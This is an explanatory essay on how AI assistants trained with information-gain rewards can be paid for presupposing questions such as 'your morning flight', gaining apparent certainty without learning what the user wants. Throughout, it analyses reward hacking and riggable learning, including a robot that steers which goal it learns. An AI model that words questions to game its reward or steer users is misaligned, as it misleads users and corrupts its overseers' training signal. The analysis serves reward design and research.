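# Presupposing yes-or-no questions that manufacture apparent information gain

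## What is a presupposing yes-or-no question, and how is a question scored?

A presupposing yes-or-no question is worded so that either answer accepts something the asker assumes. For example, answering "yes" or "no" to "Have you stopped smoking?" concedes that the person used to smoke. Such questions have become a concern in training AI assistants because developers sometimes reward an assistant for becoming more certain of what its user wants. An assistant that builds its own guess into a question can become more certain after either answer without having found out whether the guess was right. Few researchers have counted these questions directly, so the concern is based largely on the reward formulas and on research into how people answer loaded questions.

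### Training an assistant to ask

People rarely tell an assistant everything it needs. In an example from *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the request "book me a flight next week" leaves out the dates, the departure airport, the budget and how flexible the traveller is. The assistant can guess these details or ask for them.

Language models choose badly between answering and asking for clarification by default. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify*, tested a small model on questions about financial tables, such as a request for an operating loss when the table listed losses for both 2018 and 2019. When told to answer directly, the model never asked which year. When told to ask first, it asked about every query, clear or not, and its answers got worse. When the prompt left the choice to the model, it asked about 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of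 the clear ones.

Results like these lead developers towards reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes far more conversations than human volunteers would complete, so a second language model plays the user. Developers usually put the full intent in this simulated user's instructions.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They start from a very detailed description of an image, split it into separate details, hide some of them, and have a model rewrite the rest as a short, natural request. The assistant sees only the request. The simulated user has the whole description but is told to answer only what the assistant asks. When the questions end, the assistant writes its best description of the image,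 and a judge model checks which hidden details it recovered. The reward is the share of hidden details recovered.

In this design, the assistant receives a reward only at the end. If it asks an excellent question but then fails the task, it scores zero, a case Kong and colleagues call an "honorable failure". GRPO, a popular training algorithm, runs several conversations from the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If they all fail with the same score, none is reinforced, however good some of the questions were.

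Designers therefore want a reward for each question. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) describe theirs as dense feedback on the quality of every question. They concede that it gives no information about whether the questioning ultimately succeeds, so they pair it with a reward for the outcome.

### Belief, entropy and information gain

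Take a travel assistant whose user has asked for a flight on Tuesday. Two flights go that day, and the assistant thinks it 60% likely that the user wants the morning one and 40% likely that the user wants the evening one. Those probabilities are the assistant's *belief*. Its *entropy* measures, in bits, how spread out the belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_x b(x)\,\log_2 b(x)$$

Here that is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97 bits. An even split would give 1 bit, a 90/10 split about 0.47 bits, and certainty 0 bits.

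*Information gain* is the drop in entropy about the user's intent that a question *q* and its answer *a* produce:

$$IG(q,a) = H(b) - H(b \mid q,a)$$

If the assistant asks "Morning or evening?" and believes the reply, its entropy falls to zero and the gain is 0.97 bits. An answer can also produce a negative gain. If an assistant was 90% sure of the morning and the answer leaves it at fifty-fifty, its entropy rises by about half a bit, even if the answer prevented a mistake.

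Before asking, the assistant cannot know which answer will come, so designers average over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. This is the *expected information gain*:

$$EIG(q) = H(b) - \sum_a p(a \mid q)\,H(b \mid q,a)$$

The statistician Dennis Lindley derived expected information gain from Claude Shannon's information theory in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), as a way to compare experiments given what the experimenter already believes. A question to a user is an experiment in this sense. Lindley had in mind cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", but an assistant usually does have a decision to reach. M R and colleagues instead value a question by how much it improves the result. For a picture of a family at breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the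 table, and the wood probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that the value of asking equals the expected information gain when asking carries no penalty, acting reveals nothing, and the reward for the task is replaced with a reward purely for reducing uncertainty.

There is an equivalent way to write the same quantity, and it is the more useful one for spotting empty questions:

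$$EIG(q) = H(\text{answer}) - \text{average } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{intent})$$

The first term is how hard the answer is to predict now. The second is how hard it would still be to predict if we knew what the user wanted. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with made-up numbers for the game 20 Questions. The answer to "Is this person European?" is unpredictable at first (0.97 bits) but nearly certain once we know who the person is (0.17), so the question scores 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as unpredictable at first (0.89), but knowing who the person is hardly helps us predict it (0.88), so the question scores 0.01.

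If the user's intent always determines the answer, the second term is zero. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this shortcut to choose questions during a conversation, without any training. A language model sorts the remaining possibilities by whether the answer would be "yes" or "no", and an even split scores highest, at 1 bit.

All these numbers depend on the probabilities of a model called the *scorer*, which may or may not be the assistant itself. In Hartmann and colleagues' work, the model that is learning to ask questions also supplies the candidate targets and the likelihoods used to compute its reward. Li and colleagues use a frozen scorer so that the reward does not drift as the assistant changes, but freezing the scorer does not make its probabilities accurate. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to concentrate probability on a few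 hypotheses, and that even GPT-4o regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted answers earlier in the conversation.

*Apparent gain* is the drop in the scorer's entropy, while *real gain* is what the answer reveals about the user. A *self-measured uncertainty reward* increases as the scorer's entropy falls, with no check against the user's true intent. A *grounded reward* increases as the scorer gives more probability to that true intent, which the training program knows. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) describes a grounded reward for 20 Questions, based on how far each turn shifts the model's probability for the true secret. Suppose the travel assistant's belief moves from 60/40 to 90/10 in favour of the morning flight. The self-measured reward is half a bit whichever flight the traveller wants, while the grounded reward is positive only if the traveller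 wants the morning flight.

### Four questions about one flight

The assistant could put its next question in several ways.

| Question | Kind | What the answer settles about the flight | Expected real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Morning or evening?" | Neutral | Names the flight | 0.97 bits |
| "Do you want a morning flight?" | Confirmation | "No" counts against the morning | 0.97 bits |
| "You'd prefer the morning, wouldn't you?" | Leading | "No" counts against the morning, but some evening travellers say "yes" | 0.32 bits if half of them do |
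| "Shall I book an aisle seat on your morning flight?" | Presupposing | Nothing, if the user answers only about the seat | 0 bits if nobody objects |

The neutral question and the confirmation question are worth the same only because there are two flights. If there were also an afternoon flight, and the belief were 60% morning, 20% afternoon and 20% evening, the neutral question would be worth 1.37 bits and the confirmation question 0.97, because "no" would leave two flights possible. The confirmation question is still honest and often sensible, since a user who wants another flight can just answer "no".

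The leading question pushes the user towards one answer. If half of the travellers who want the evening flight say "yes" anyway, 80% of all travellers say "yes", and only three quarters of those want the morning flight. A scorer that accounted for this would give the question 0.32 bits on average.

The aisle-seat question has a different defect. Suppose half of all travellers like aisle seats, whatever time they fly. The answer is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, even if we know which flight the traveller wants, so it gives no information about the flight time, just like the answer to the thrash-metal question. This holds as long as evening travellers don't object to "your morning flight". If they all objected, an answer about the seat alone would show that the traveller wants the morning flight, and the question would provide the full 0.97 bits. Its real information gain therefore depends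 on how readily people object.

### Why "no" leaves the guess standing

Leading questions and presupposing questions are easy to confuse because both reveal what the asker thinks. Linguists call leading questions "biased polar questions", where "polar" means yes-or-no. Ladd (1981), in *A first look at the semantics and pragmatics of negative questions*, treated negative questions and tag questions ("…, wouldn't you?") as a problem about what the negation in them applies to. *Biased Polar Questions*, a review by Romero (2024), compares "Is Jane coming?", "Is Jane not coming?" and "Isn't Jane coming?". All three raise the same issue, but they are not interchangeable, because the choice depends on what the speaker expected beforehand and on what evidence has come up during the conversation. Büring and Gunlogson (2000) argued that even the plain positive form is inappropriate when there is compelling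 evidence for the opposite. For example, "Do you want a morning flight?" is an odd question to ask someone who has just said they never get up before ten.

This kind of bias makes one answer easier to give, but it doesn't rule out the other. A traveller can still turn down the morning by answering "no" to "You'd prefer the morning, wouldn't you?"

One classical definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) traces to Frege and Strawson, is that one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is true or false. Answering "yes" puts the first sentence forward as true and answering "no" puts it forward as false, so both answers accept the presupposition. The entry's example is "It's the knave that stole the tarts", which implies both that the knave did something illegal and that somebody stole the tarts. "It isn't the knave that stole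 the tarts" and "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" no longer imply that the knave did something illegal, but they still imply that somebody stole the tarts. Linguists call this survival *projection*, and they use negation as a standard test for it. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) gives a version based on what speakers commit themselves to, in which anyone who accepts or denies "Fred knows that the earth moves" is presumed to accept that the earth moves.

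The same test separates the travel assistant's questions. "You don't want an aisle seat on your morning flight" still implies that the user is taking a morning flight, while "You don't want a morning flight" does not. The possessive "your" introduces the presupposition here, but many other ordinary constructions can do the same, including verbs such as "know" and "stop" and clauses with "before" or "after". For example, "Do you need a taxi before you take the morning flight?" also presupposes that the user is taking the morning flight.

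A user can still reject the assumption, but only by going beyond the question asked. The encyclopedia's model reply is "Certainly not: there is no knave here", where the second clause rejects the assumption. The traveller could similarly say "No, and I wanted the evening flight." A bare "no" is harder to interpret. Some theories distinguish a negation that keeps the presupposition from one that rejects it, and a traveller who wants the evening flight and says only "no" may well be rejecting the whole proposal. A scorer that takes the word to mean "no aisle seat, thanks" will count it as evidence for the morning flight. A scheme that sorts replies into "yes" and "no", as Hu and colleagues do, has no separate category for an objection to the question itself.

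Users may not object to what a question presupposes. When a speaker takes something new for granted, listeners usually accept it and carry on, which linguists call *accommodation*. The linguist Lauri Karttunen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that the listener is "entitled and expected" to do so. Accommodation works best when the new information is not contentious, which suggests that a traveller with a firm need for the evening would speak up, while one with a mild preference might not. A simulated user instructed never to volunteer details has a further reason not to object.

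A presupposing question produces apparent information gain only when the scorer treats the built-in guess as the user's own testimony because the user did not dispute it. Both "yes" and "no" to the aisle-seat question then raise the probability of a morning flight above 60%, and a self-measured reward goes up either way. A scorer that keeps the flight time at 60/40 until the user says something about it gives the aisle-seat question no gain. "Morning or evening?" has no built-in guess, so even a scorer that accepts undisputed guesses would not misread the answer.

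## How can every answer look informative?

The aisle-seat question scores well only if the scorer becomes surer of the morning flight whether the answer is "yes" or "no". *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this reasoning with the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Probability theory doesn't allow an observation and its opposite to both make guilt more likely.

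### What a coherent belief can't do

Let *M* mean that the user wants the morning flight, and suppose for now that the user will answer either "yes" or "no". Every user who wants the morning gives one answer or the other, so

$$P(M) = P(\text{yes})\,P(M \mid \text{yes}) + P(\text{no})\,P(M \mid \text{no})$$

The right-hand side averages the two beliefs the scorer might end up with, weighted by how likely each answer is. This average has to equal the scorer's present belief, 0.6. If "yes" and "no" both led to a belief above 0.6, their average would be too, whatever the weights. Yudkowsky named this rule *conservation of expected evidence*. Statisticians call a belief that obeys it a *martingale*, meaning a quantity whose expected next value is its present value.

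The rule also limits how far a likely answer can move the scorer's belief. Suppose the belief is 0.6 and the scorer assigns "yes" a probability of 80%. If "yes" raises the belief to 0.7, "no" must lower it to 0.2. Even if "no" ruled out the morning completely, "yes" could raise the belief only to 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Both answers can still lower the entropy, as they do for an honest question like "Morning or evening?" With two flights and a 60/40 belief in favour of the morning, entropy falls only if the belief in the morning goes above 0.6 or below 0.4. The average belief across the answers has to stay at 0.6, so if both answers lower the entropy, one of them must make the evening flight more likely than the morning one. An agent with a coherent scorer can therefore earn a reward whichever answer it gets only if its question could overturn its guess.

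The expected information gain also can't exceed the entropy of the answer, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and only 0.72 bits if "yes" comes 80% of the time. This limit applies to the average, so a single answer can exceed it. With eight equally likely flights, "Is it the 6 a.m. on Monday?" gains 3 bits if the answer is "yes" but only 0.19 if it is "no". Since "yes" comes one time in eight, the average is 0.54 bits.

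### A question that pays either way

The following numbers are an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose 80% of travellers say "yes" to "Shall I book an aisle seat on your morning flight?", whichever flight they want, and nobody objects to the wording. The real gain is still zero. Now suppose the scorer moves to 0.9 in favour of the morning after "yes" and to 0.8 after "no". Its entropy falls from 0.971 bits to 0.469 or 0.722, and the apparent gain is

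$$0.971 - (0.8 \times 0.469 + 0.2 \times 0.722) = 0.451 \text{ bits}$$

The average belief afterwards is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88, compared with 0.6 before. A designer can detect the error from this gap without knowing what any particular traveller wanted.

We can measure the damage with the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the truth. If 60% of travellers want the morning flight, the average log score falls by 0.389 bits. The score rises by 0.551 bits on average for morning travellers, because the scorer now gives the right flight a higher probability, but falls by 1.8 bits for evening travellers, because it gives the wrong flight a much higher one. If more than about 77% of travellers wanted the morning flight, the scorer's original probability for that flight was too low, and raising it would improve the average log score even though the question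 provided no information.

Another possible reward is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the old belief *b* to the new belief *b′*, which measures how far the belief has moved:

$$D = \sum_x b'(x)\,\log_2 \frac{b'(x)}{b(x)}$$

The divergence is 0.326 bits after "yes" and 0.132 after "no", or 0.288 on average. It is never negative, so any change in belief counts as a gain. A change from 60/40 to 40/60, for example, leaves the entropy the same but still counts as 0.117 bits.

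| Question and scorer | Average belief in the morning afterwards | Drop in entropy | Divergence | Change in log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Morning or evening?", answered truthfully | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.971 | +0.971 |
| Aisle seat, scorer ignores the built-in guess | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aisle seat, scorer accepts the built-in guess | 0.88 | 0.451 | 0.288 | −0.389 |

When a coherent scorer reads the answers correctly, the last three columns agree. They differ in the bottom row because the average belief has drifted. Only the log score, which requires knowing the truth, is negative there.

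If only the flight counts, training should favour the neutral question, which earns more than twice as much as the presupposing one. But the seat is usually part of what the user wants too, and the answer settles it, which is worth another 0.722 bits. The presupposing question then earns 1.17 bits in one turn, more than "Morning or evening?" earns and more than any yes-or-no answer can convey on average. Without the words "on your morning flight", it would earn only 0.722 bits.

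Presupposing questions have less of an advantage if the agent can ask unlimited questions. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* that the gains from successive steps add up to the total drop in entropy. An agent that asks about the flight and then about the seat therefore earns as much as one that assumes the flight, if users answer clearly. Presupposing questions earn more when questions are limited or penalized, or when honest answers would leave some doubt. The reward can't distinguish the two agents because the total depends only on how certain the scorer was at the beginning and at the end.

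### When the scorer learns from the question

The proof assumes that a single set of probabilities covers both the user's intent and the user's answer, but a language model may not have one. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a model implies different joint probabilities depending on whether it generates the intent or the answer first. If a designer asks the model for probabilities before and after an exchange, the two sets need not be consistent.

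Every answer can look informative if the scorer treats the wording of the question as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the mistake with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. When the model watches the expert, it can correctly infer from the expert's choice where the prize is. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked.

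The remedy in the mathematics is to treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, written do(*a*), which cuts the link from the hidden fact to the choice:

$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \text{do}(\text{open box 1})) = P(\text{prize in box 1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn from its own actions, "but only from their effects". For the travel assistant, the effect is the user's reply.

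When a human travel agent says "your morning flight", the customer has usually already said that it is the morning flight. A model trained on such conversations could reasonably treat the phrase as evidence that the customer has confirmed this, but it would be wrong to do so when the phrase came from an assistant that was guessing.

Suppose the scorer's belief jumps from 0.6 to 0.88 as soon as it reads the question, and the answer then moves it to 0.9 or 0.8. The second step satisfies conservation of expected evidence, since 0.88 is the probability-weighted average of the two. But about 0.44 of the 0.45 bits of apparent information gain arrive before the user replies, and the reply adds only 0.01.

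Several experiments suggest that language models become more confident in this way, although none tests an agent's own presupposing questions. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, models guessed a city from a series of hints. The researchers sometimes replaced the latest hint with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." They measured the probability the model gave to its guess being true. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rose from 74% to 85%, slightly more than after a real hint. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it rose from 52% to 67%, compared with 81% after a real hint.

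The other two models showed no significant rise, and in a 20 Questions task the empty exchange lowered this measure by about 4 points on average. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked whether the hints were enough to show that the guess was the only correct answer, confidence usually fell after the empty exchange. For Llama 3.1 70B on the city task, it dropped from 14% to 3%. An exchange with no information can therefore produce apparent gain, depending on the model, the task and how the designer measures confidence. The empty exchange also had no guess built into it, so the result is about extra conversation rather than presupposition.

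*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) varied how strongly queries presupposed a claim. It turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five queries, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. The more strongly a query presupposed the claim, the more often models agreed with it, whether or not it was true. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. These presuppositions came from users, and the models could have checked them against factual knowledge, but a scorer can't use such knowledge to check which flight a stranger wants.

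Models may discount a statement that is marked as second-hand, but a presupposition carries no such marker. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a sentence that made some conclusion more or less likely, introduced either as something the model had learned or with "Someone said that". The second wording moved their probabilities less in 13 of 15 set-ups, but the reduction was only 2 to 9 points, while the sentences moved them by 16 to 29 points overall.

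There is also evidence that models break conservation of expected evidence when they read their own output. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes work by Falck and colleagues (2024) in which a model shifts its own predictions, on average, by querying itself and adding the results to its context. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this for written reasoning. A judge model rated how strongly each model believed a claim as its reasoning went on, and the researchers checked whether the earlier belief predicted the direction of the change. It wouldn't for a coherent reasoner, but it did in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, where models leaning towards a claim tended to lean further. On forecasting questions, a stronger tendency was associated with less accurate forecasts.

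*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to agents that choose what to try next, and warns that noise in the belief estimates biases the test. Independent noise in the earlier estimate would make models seem to retreat from their beliefs, so such noise can't explain the pattern He and colleagues found. However, their models were arguing with themselves, not reading users' replies.

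### When the reply means less than it seems

A scorer that ignores the wording can still overstate the gain by trusting the replies too much. Take the leading question, "You'd prefer the morning, wouldn't you?", and suppose again that half of the evening travellers say "yes". A scorer that treats every reply as certainly true reports a gain of 0.971 bits, three times the real gain of 0.32. Its calculation is internally consistent, because it predicts "yes" from 60% of travellers, which would keep its average belief in a morning preference at 0.6. The error shows up only when someone counts the actual answers and finds that 80% of travellers say "yes", which raises that average to 0.8.

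Here "no" still counts against the morning. For both answers to raise the belief, the scorer has to be wrong about something else, and an obvious candidate is how readily users object. The proof assumed that "yes" and "no" were the only replies. If users can also say "I'm not taking the morning flight", then "yes" and "no" can both correctly raise the belief, because the objection would lower it. Suppose four in five evening travellers would object. Then an answer that addresses only the seat should raise the scorer's belief from 0.6 to about 0.88. A scorer that reaches that figure may be assuming that evening travellers will usually object, and the inference is invalid if the simulated user never does.

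A presupposing question can also change what the user says later. A traveller who didn't correct "your morning flight" may assume that the evening flight is full, or may not want to reopen the matter. Suppose the assistant then asks neutrally, "Morning or evening?", and half of the evening travellers answer "morning" because of the earlier question. The real gain from the neutral question falls from 0.971 bits to 0.32, the same as if it had been a leading question. How often simulated users and people do this is an empirical question, but no adjustment to the scorer can fully recover what they no longer say.

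### Choosing what to learn by choosing what to ask

Researchers had studied agents that steer their own learning before anyone rewarded language models for asking questions. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that has to find out what its goal is while already pursuing it. A *learning process*, in their terms, is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible goals once the agent has acted and seen the results. They call the process *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change, on average, what it ends up learning. Formally, the sum

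$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

must be the same for every way of behaving π. Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, and *e*(*h*) is the average of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities after that history. The same must hold from any point partway through. If the sum depends on π, the process is *riggable*.

The main example is a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and who will treat either parent's answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother then makes banking the child's goal, and asking the father makes it medicine, so the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. An agent that maximises its reward asks the mother, even if asking her loses it 1 point under either goal, because 9 points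 as a banker is still more than 1 as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a small grid to see how this affects behaviour. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the robot could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. Instead it learned to walk to her first, hear the answer it already knew, and come back, which scored 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it learned to ask neither of them. It stayed formally undecided and took the money, which earned 4.9 by its own scoring and −0.1 by the goal that either parent would have given it.

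Their paper doesn't discuss loaded questions, but the definition fits the travel assistant. After "Morning or evening?", the scorer's average belief is 60% morning and 40% evening. After the aisle-seat question, it is 88% and 12%. The scorer's average final belief depends on which question the assistant asks, so its learning process is riggable. The incentive differs slightly. The robot steers towards the goal that is easiest to satisfy, while an assistant with a self-measured uncertainty reward earns the same for certainty about either flight. The assistant therefore has reason to push whichever belief is easiest to strengthen, which will usually be its current guess.

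An assistant can make every answer look informative when it is free to word its own questions. Armstrong (2018), in *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, imagines a forum bot that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can send only a fixed request for the password, it cannot cheat. If it can send any message, its best strategy is to tell every user the password and then let them all in. An assistant that writes its own questions can likewise supply the answer as it asks.

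An unriggable process can still learn the wrong thing. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, and the mother's answer was the correct one. Asking either parent gave even odds of each answer, so the process was unriggable. The father stood closer, so the robot learned to ask him. It expected 5.2 points but really earned 2.45, because the parents disagreed half the time.

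The same thing can happen with the travel assistant. Suppose it asks "Aisle or window?" and 60% of travellers say "aisle" whichever flight they want. If the scorer treats "aisle" as meaning the morning flight and "window" as meaning the evening one, its average belief in the morning flight stays at 0.6, and it reports a gain of 0.971 bits from an answer that reveals nothing about the flight. Comparing average beliefs before and after would catch the presupposing question but not this one. To catch this one, the designer has to compare the scorer's belief with the flight each traveller wanted.

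## Which reward formulas pay for such questions?

We can compare reward formulas by applying each to the aisle-seat question under the same assumptions as before: 60% of travellers want the morning flight, 80% say "yes" to the seat whichever flight they want, and nobody objects to the wording. The scorer's probability for the morning flight rises from 60% to 90% after "yes" and to 80% after "no". None of the papers tested its reward on a question like this, so the results below are deduced from the formulas except where the text describes an experiment. Results are in bits unless stated otherwise and count only information about the flight unless the seat is mentioned.

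### Certainty and accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a tutor model to work out how each student prefers to learn. A separate scorer, which stays fixed during training, reads the conversation and gives a probability *p*(*u*) to each type of student *u*. The true type is *u\**, and there are *n* types. Five of their six rewards fit in a small table:

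| | Level after the turn | Change during the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | $\log n - H(p_{t+1})$ | $H(p_t) - H(p_{t+1})$ |
| Accuracy | $p_{t+1}(u^*) - 1/n$ | $p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$ |
| Log accuracy | | $\log p_{t+1}(u^*) - \log p_t(u^*)$ |

The sixth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one. For the change in certainty, the table uses the sign that follows from definitions elsewhere in the paper. The paper prints that formula with the opposite sign, which would reward the tutor for becoming less sure.

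The certainty rewards and the divergence don't use *u\**, so they reward the aisle-seat question whichever flight the traveller wants. The change in certainty still averages 0.451 and the divergence 0.288.

The accuracy rewards do use *u\**, but that doesn't always stop them from rewarding such questions. The change in accuracy, measured as a probability, averages +0.28 for morning travellers and −0.28 for evening travellers. Since there are more morning travellers, the question receives an average reward of 0.056 without providing any information about the flight. The reward for a belief *b* in the morning flight averages 0.6*b* + 0.4(1 − *b*), which keeps rising until *b* reaches 1. Exaggerating a guess therefore increases the average reward whenever the guess is right more than half the time. If the two types of user were equally common, the average gain would be zero.

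The change in log accuracy, which is the change in log score from the previous section, penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Its average is −0.389, and would be positive only if the guess were right more than about 77% of the time. A designer who wants to discourage presupposing questions therefore has to choose carefully among grounded rewards.

### What the shaping theorem protects

Wan and colleagues had a theoretical reason to reward changes. *Reward shaping* means adding an extra reward to make learning easier, and the danger is that the extra reward changes which behaviour is best. They cite a theorem by Eck and colleagues (2013) that rules this out for one kind of reward. Let φ be a *potential*, a function that assigns a number to each belief, and replace the task reward *R* with

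$$r_t = R_t + \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Whatever behaviour maximizes the new reward also maximizes the old one.

The proof works because the additions cancel, or *telescope*. If we set γ to 1 for simplicity, each turn adds the potential of the new belief, and the next turn subtracts it again. Over a conversation of *T* turns, all that remains is

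$$\phi(b_T) - \phi(b_0)$$

The assistant can't affect the starting belief, but it can affect the final one, so the final potential must also disappear. Discounting shrinks it toward zero in an endless conversation, but in a finite one the designer has to set the potential to zero when the conversation ends.

Suppose the potential is certainty, 1 − *H*. It starts at 0.029 and averages 0.480 after the aisle-seat question, so the question's average reward is 0.451. If the final step subtracts the 0.480, the total is −0.029, the same as for a conversation with a neutral question or no question. The presupposing question then has no advantage, even though the scorer is still wrong about the flight.

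The training rewards that Wan and colleagues list have neither the discount nor this final subtraction. Their total therefore depends on how certain or accurate the scorer is at the end, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. The researchers also weighted these rewards heavily, multiplying them by 9 before adding them to the reward for the lesson.

The theorem also assumes that the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and that the task reward is an average over that belief, so the "best" behaviour is best according to the agent's own belief. Suppose the task reward is 1 for booking the right flight and 0 for booking the wrong one. Booking the morning flight immediately has an expected reward of 0.6. Booking it after the aisle-seat question appears to have an expected reward of 0.88, although just as many travellers end up on the wrong flight. An agent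 could prefer the presupposing question without any shaping, and under the theorem, shaping would preserve that preference. This particular problem need not arise in the tutor experiment, where a separate model scored the lesson.

Wan and colleagues state the theorem for potentials that depend only on the belief, but their accuracy potentials also depend on the user's true type. The cancellation still works, because the type doesn't change during a conversation.

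Level rewards don't telescope. A reward for the level of certainty gives about 0.48 on the turn of the aisle-seat question and again on every later turn, even if nobody says anything useful. An assistant that asks the question and then chats for two turns earns 1.44, more than the 1 bit it would earn by asking "Morning or evening?" and finishing. In the tutor experiment, rewarding the level of accuracy did lead to longer conversations.

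The divergence doesn't telescope either. Suppose the scorer moves from 60% to 90% after a presupposing question and back to 60% when the user expresses doubt. The changes in certainty sum to zero, but the divergence reward is 0.33 for the rise and 0.45 for the fall.

### Settling an attribute for good

A scorer can also jump straight to certainty. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, trained an assistant to find out what kind of scientific diagram a user wants. They describe a diagram by a list of attributes, such as its layout and colours, and treat the attributes as independent. The starting probabilities come from counting how often each value occurs in a collection of existing diagrams. A language model, the *parser*, reads each answer and decides which attributes it settles. The entropy of a settled attribute becomes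 zero, so the reward for a turn is

$$r_t = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{settled}} H(P_t(V_i))$$

where *V*ᵢ is attribute *i*. The value that the parser records doesn't appear in the formula. Settling an attribute wrongly earns as much as settling it correctly.

For the travel assistant, the reward depends on the parser. If the parser treats a reply to the aisle-seat question as settling only the seat, the reward is 0.722, which is fair. If it also treats "your morning flight" as settled, the reward is 0.722 + 0.971 = 1.693 after either answer. The assistant would get the same total by asking about the flight and the seat separately.

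Sun and colleagues first define information gain as a divergence, then replace it with the drop in entropy. The two are equal on average if the answers come up as often as the scorer expects. But if the parser records "morning" for everyone, the divergence for the flight is log₂(1/0.6) = 0.737, while the entropy formula gives 0.971, so the substitution gives the presupposing question a higher reward.

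Once the parser has settled on a flight, that attribute has no entropy left. Asking "Did you want the morning flight?" therefore also earns no reward, even if the user answers "no" and prevents a mistake.

In the training simulation, a model that knows the correct diagram uses templates to answer questions, which Sun and colleagues say keeps the parser accurate. They also trained a version in which this model added irrelevant remarks to its answers, and the resulting assistant performed about as well. They attribute this to the fact that irrelevant remarks settle no attribute and so earn no reward. A presupposition can still earn reward, because it concerns an attribute that the parser is looking for.

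### The question's share and the answer's share

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a grounded reward. Their model watches a customer-service agent and can ask the customer a question after the agent has used a tool, such as an order look-up. During training, the program knows the customer's true goal *G\**, written as a short text of *L* tokens (words or parts of words). If *x* is the conversation so far, the reward for a question *Q* and answer *A* is

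$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

The probabilities come from the same model that asks the questions. Apart from the division by *L*, the reward is the change in log accuracy, so it should average −0.389 for the aisle-seat question.

However, the "before" context contains neither the question nor the answer, while the "after" context contains both. We can separate their effects by adding and subtracting the probability after the question alone. Leaving out the division by *L*,

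$$R = \underbrace{\log \frac{P(G^* \mid x, Q)}{P(G^* \mid x)}}_{\text{question's share}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(G^* \mid x, Q, A)}{P(G^* \mid x, Q)}}_{\text{answer's share}}$$

Deng and colleagues derive a formula that contains only the answer's share. They reason that the customer has a goal before anyone asks about it, so the question can't change the goal's probability. This is true of the customer's actual goal, but a language model that reads "your morning flight" may still change the probabilities it assigns to possible goals.

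In the earlier case, the scorer moves to 88% after reading the question and then to 90% or 80% after reading the answer. The question's share averages +0.55 for morning travellers and −1.74 for evening travellers, or −0.363 overall. The answer's share averages −0.026, which is slightly negative because the scorer wrongly treats the seat preference as evidence about the flight.

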